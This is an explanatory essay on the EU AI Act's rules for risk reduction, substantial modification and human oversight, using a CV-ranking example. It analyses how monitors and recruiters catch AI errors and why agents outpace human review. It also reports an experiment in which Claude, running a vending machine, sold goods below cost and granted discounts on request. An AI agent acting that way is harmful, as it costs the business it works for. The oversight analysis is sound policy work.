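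Adding up harms can also hide an infringement. Suppose recruiters working alone wrongly reject 60 well-qualified applicants, 10 with foreign diplomas and 50 without. With the ranker, they wrongly reject 40, of whom 25 have foreign diplomas. The total has fallen by a third, but the number of applicants with foreign diplomas who are wrongly rejected has more than doubled. This may be indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, and the benefit to other applicants does not cancel it.

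The wording of Article 9 became less strict during the negotiations. The European Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, which *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* calls an exacting standard that leaves no room for considering cost. The adopted text requires what is "technically feasible" through "adequate" design. Providers can therefore argue more easily that they did not have to make a further improvement.

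Refusing to set any limit would not eliminate discrimination, however, because an employer that rejected every imperfect system would still rely on recruiters, who also discriminate. Nor does a limit legalise the harm below it, since an applicant who has suffered discrimination can still sue. A limit is useful because it makes the company look for the harm and record a figure that an authority can dispute. The company needs a separate figure for each group to reveal cases like the one above.

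### A product that changes after its assessment

An industrial press changes little in the five months after it passes its assessment, but a CV ranker may be updated three times in that period. The Act therefore requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

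The concept of substantial modification predates the AI Act. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report that received support or input from Apple and Microsoft among others, traces it to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures. The manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. A similar definition will apply to machinery from January 2027.

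The Act goes further than established product-safety practice by exempting pre-determined changes from a new conformity assessment when a system keeps learning after sale. An assessor therefore approves a range of versions that do not exist yet.

To illustrate the difficulty, CERRE describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The table gives CERRE's examples, with a last column that applies them to oversight.

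| Change | Is it substantial? | Possible effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it for promotions, feeds it staff records and adds video analysis | Probably, unless the first assessment covered this | Recruiters review material on which nobody has tested them |
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear | Recruiters may not know what makes a good specialist |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Unclear | Errors may move to other groups of applicants |
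| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear | Recruiters have a longer shortlist to check |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on what the first assessment foresaw | Errors may become harder to recognise |

If such a change transfers the provider's obligations to the retailer, the 2026 amendment requires the original vendor to help, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing.

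CERRE also points out that the provider has a strategic choice over how broad to make the first assessment. A broad plan spares it later assessments, but may allow updates that make the outcome worse. Suppose the plan allows any update that keeps the ranker's accuracy at 95% or more. Before an update, the ranker makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and recruiters catch 30, which leaves 20. After the update, it makes 40 errors, but they look more plausible and recruiters catch only 12, which leaves 28. The plan allows this update even though more errors go uncaught. A plan that also set a minimum detection rate and required recruiters to be retested after major updates would prevent this.

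Changes can also do harm without altering the product that an overseer uses. In CERRE's hospital example, one company's software estimates the risk of surgery, and another company's ward monitor uses that estimate to set its alarm limits. An update that makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients also slightly changes what its scores mean, so the unchanged ward monitor may perform worse. A nurse might see fewer alarms and not know why. Neither company has necessarily made a substantial modification.

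But requiring a new assessment for every change would also harm people. If the maker of the mammography reader found that the system missed tumours in dense breast tissue, it might have to wait months for a notified body to assess the correction before supplying it.

### Does product safety ever certify human performance?

Medical devices already undergo usability tests, which examine how people use the product, and aviation goes further in assessing people. Both practices count against the argument a provider could make that documents alone satisfy Article 14 because product law certifies only products.

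The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's specification CS 25.1302 covers equipment that the crew of a large aeroplane uses from their seats. The manufacturer must show that qualified crew members trained on the equipment can safely carry out their tasks with it. The equipment must behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, enable them to manage the errors one can reasonably expect in service. For instance, a pilot who enters the wrong altitude should be able to notice and correct it. The agency accepts several kinds of evidence, including design descriptions, evaluations with pilots in a simulator and flight tests, and new or complex designs need more of it. A provider could use the same method to show that an overseer can catch an AI system's errors, although the specification deals with pilots' own errors.

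Rules on automated driving require the car to check during use that the driver is available. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The car may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver and, after 15 seconds at most, asks them to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, normally starting to slow down no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

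Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system. This is much closer to what an aircraft manufacturer has to show than to a certification that a particular pilot or driver will perform well, which neither aviation nor vehicle regulation provides.

Several conditions make these checks feasible. Pilots hold a licence and a rating for the type of aircraft, and they repeat their simulator checks regularly, so "qualified" has a definite meaning. A simulator trial also costs little compared with developing an airliner. The driver's task is narrow, and a camera can detect whether her eyes are open. Recruiters have no equivalent licence, so the CV company would have to decide for itself who counts as qualified.

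The driving rules also require the car to stop if the driver fails to take over. Article 14 does not expressly require a similar safeguard, but a provider could build one in. For example, the ranker could stop presenting new files to a recruiter who has confirmed sixty rejections in four minutes, although speed is only a rough sign of inattention.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, but under the 2026 amendment the European Commission must take them into account in a wider set of aviation rules. Aviation manufacturers already have to produce evidence about crews, so Article 14 may end up stricter in practice for AI used in cockpits than for AI used in personnel management.

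### Is product-safety law the wrong form for protecting rights?

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the 2021 draft would let standards bodies without experience of fundamental rights write the rules that matter, and let providers assess themselves against those rules. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung (2024) argue in *The European Union's AI Act* that product-safety techniques are poorly suited to protecting rights, because whether an interference with a right is justified depends on the context and calls for legal judgement, which a technical standard cannot supply. A company could therefore complete every procedure while the people affected gained little protection.

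The first argument for product-safety law is that rights claims depend on someone noticing the harm and suing. Product-safety law places duties on the company that has the data and the designers, before anyone is harmed. It also gives providers one set of rules for the whole EU and uses existing authorities and procedures. Discrimination and data-protection law still apply.

Legislators also addressed part of the 2021 criticism by adding to the final Act a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation. But as Gardhouse and colleagues note, the Act still gives individuals no right to sue over a breach. An applicant who wants to sue has to rely on other laws.

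The critics' best point is that the Act lets the seller make the first decision on questions about rights, such as whether it is enough to catch 60% of the ranker's errors when most of the missed ones affect applicants with foreign diplomas. Legislators could change this without abandoning product-safety law, for example by having a public authority set the limits after consulting equality bodies.

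### AI agents and steps that nobody can review in time

An AI agent pursues a goal through a long series of its own actions, such as searching, sending messages and operating other software. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. The Wall Street Journal tried an improved version, which lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A person approving the discounts one at a time might have found each one harmless.

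According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Article 14(4) assumes that overseers can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. An automatic shutdown works only if the designers foresaw the event that should trigger it, and reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. For example, an employer can put a rejected candidate back on a list, but not once she has taken another job.

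An AI agent can also work too fast for a person to check every step. Suppose a recruitment agent handles 400 applications in an hour and takes 25 steps for each, or 10,000 steps in all. A recruiter who needs ten seconds per step can review 360 of them in that time. If 1% of the steps are wrong, she will on average see fewer than four of the 100 errors.

It may be unclear whether the Act's high-risk rules apply at all. CERRE considers a general-purpose assistant that a company licenses for all its employees. Personnel staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, although nobody bought it for recruitment. A company that gives such a system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, but CERRE finds this rule poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The 2026 amendment includes "Agentic AI" in its list of codes for notified bodies, but this will not help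 with a recruitment agent, which its provider assesses without a notified body.

If the rules do apply, Article 14 is more naturally read as requiring a provider to limit what an agent may do when people cannot effectively oversee it, though no court has decided the point. Paragraph 3 requires measures commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy, so greater autonomy is a reason for stronger measures. A provider might argue that the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and that nobody can review 10,000 steps in an hour, but that reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 3.

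The provider could use the order of risk reduction from machinery safety as a guide. It could first design the agent without the ability to send rejections. It could then add guards, such as a limit on the number of messages and a two-day delay before any decision takes effect, which leaves time to reverse it. Next, a monitoring program could flag suspicious steps. The provider would rely on the recruiter's attention only after taking these measures.

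Such a provider would have to test the monitor and the recruiter together. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of the 100 wrong steps, along with 200 correct ones. The recruiter can review these 280 steps in 47 minutes. If she recognises 60% of the wrong ones, she stops 48 errors, and 52 get through. A provider that reported only the monitor's 80% would overstate the share of errors that oversight stops, which is 48%.

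For decisions with serious consequences, a person may still have to look at each case. If all 400 applications ended in a proposed rejection and the recruiter spent three minutes on each, she would need 20 hours, and the employer would lose much of the time it hoped to save. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that effective oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. The lost time may persuade an employer not to use an agent for this task, but it is not evidence that a quicker review would be effective.
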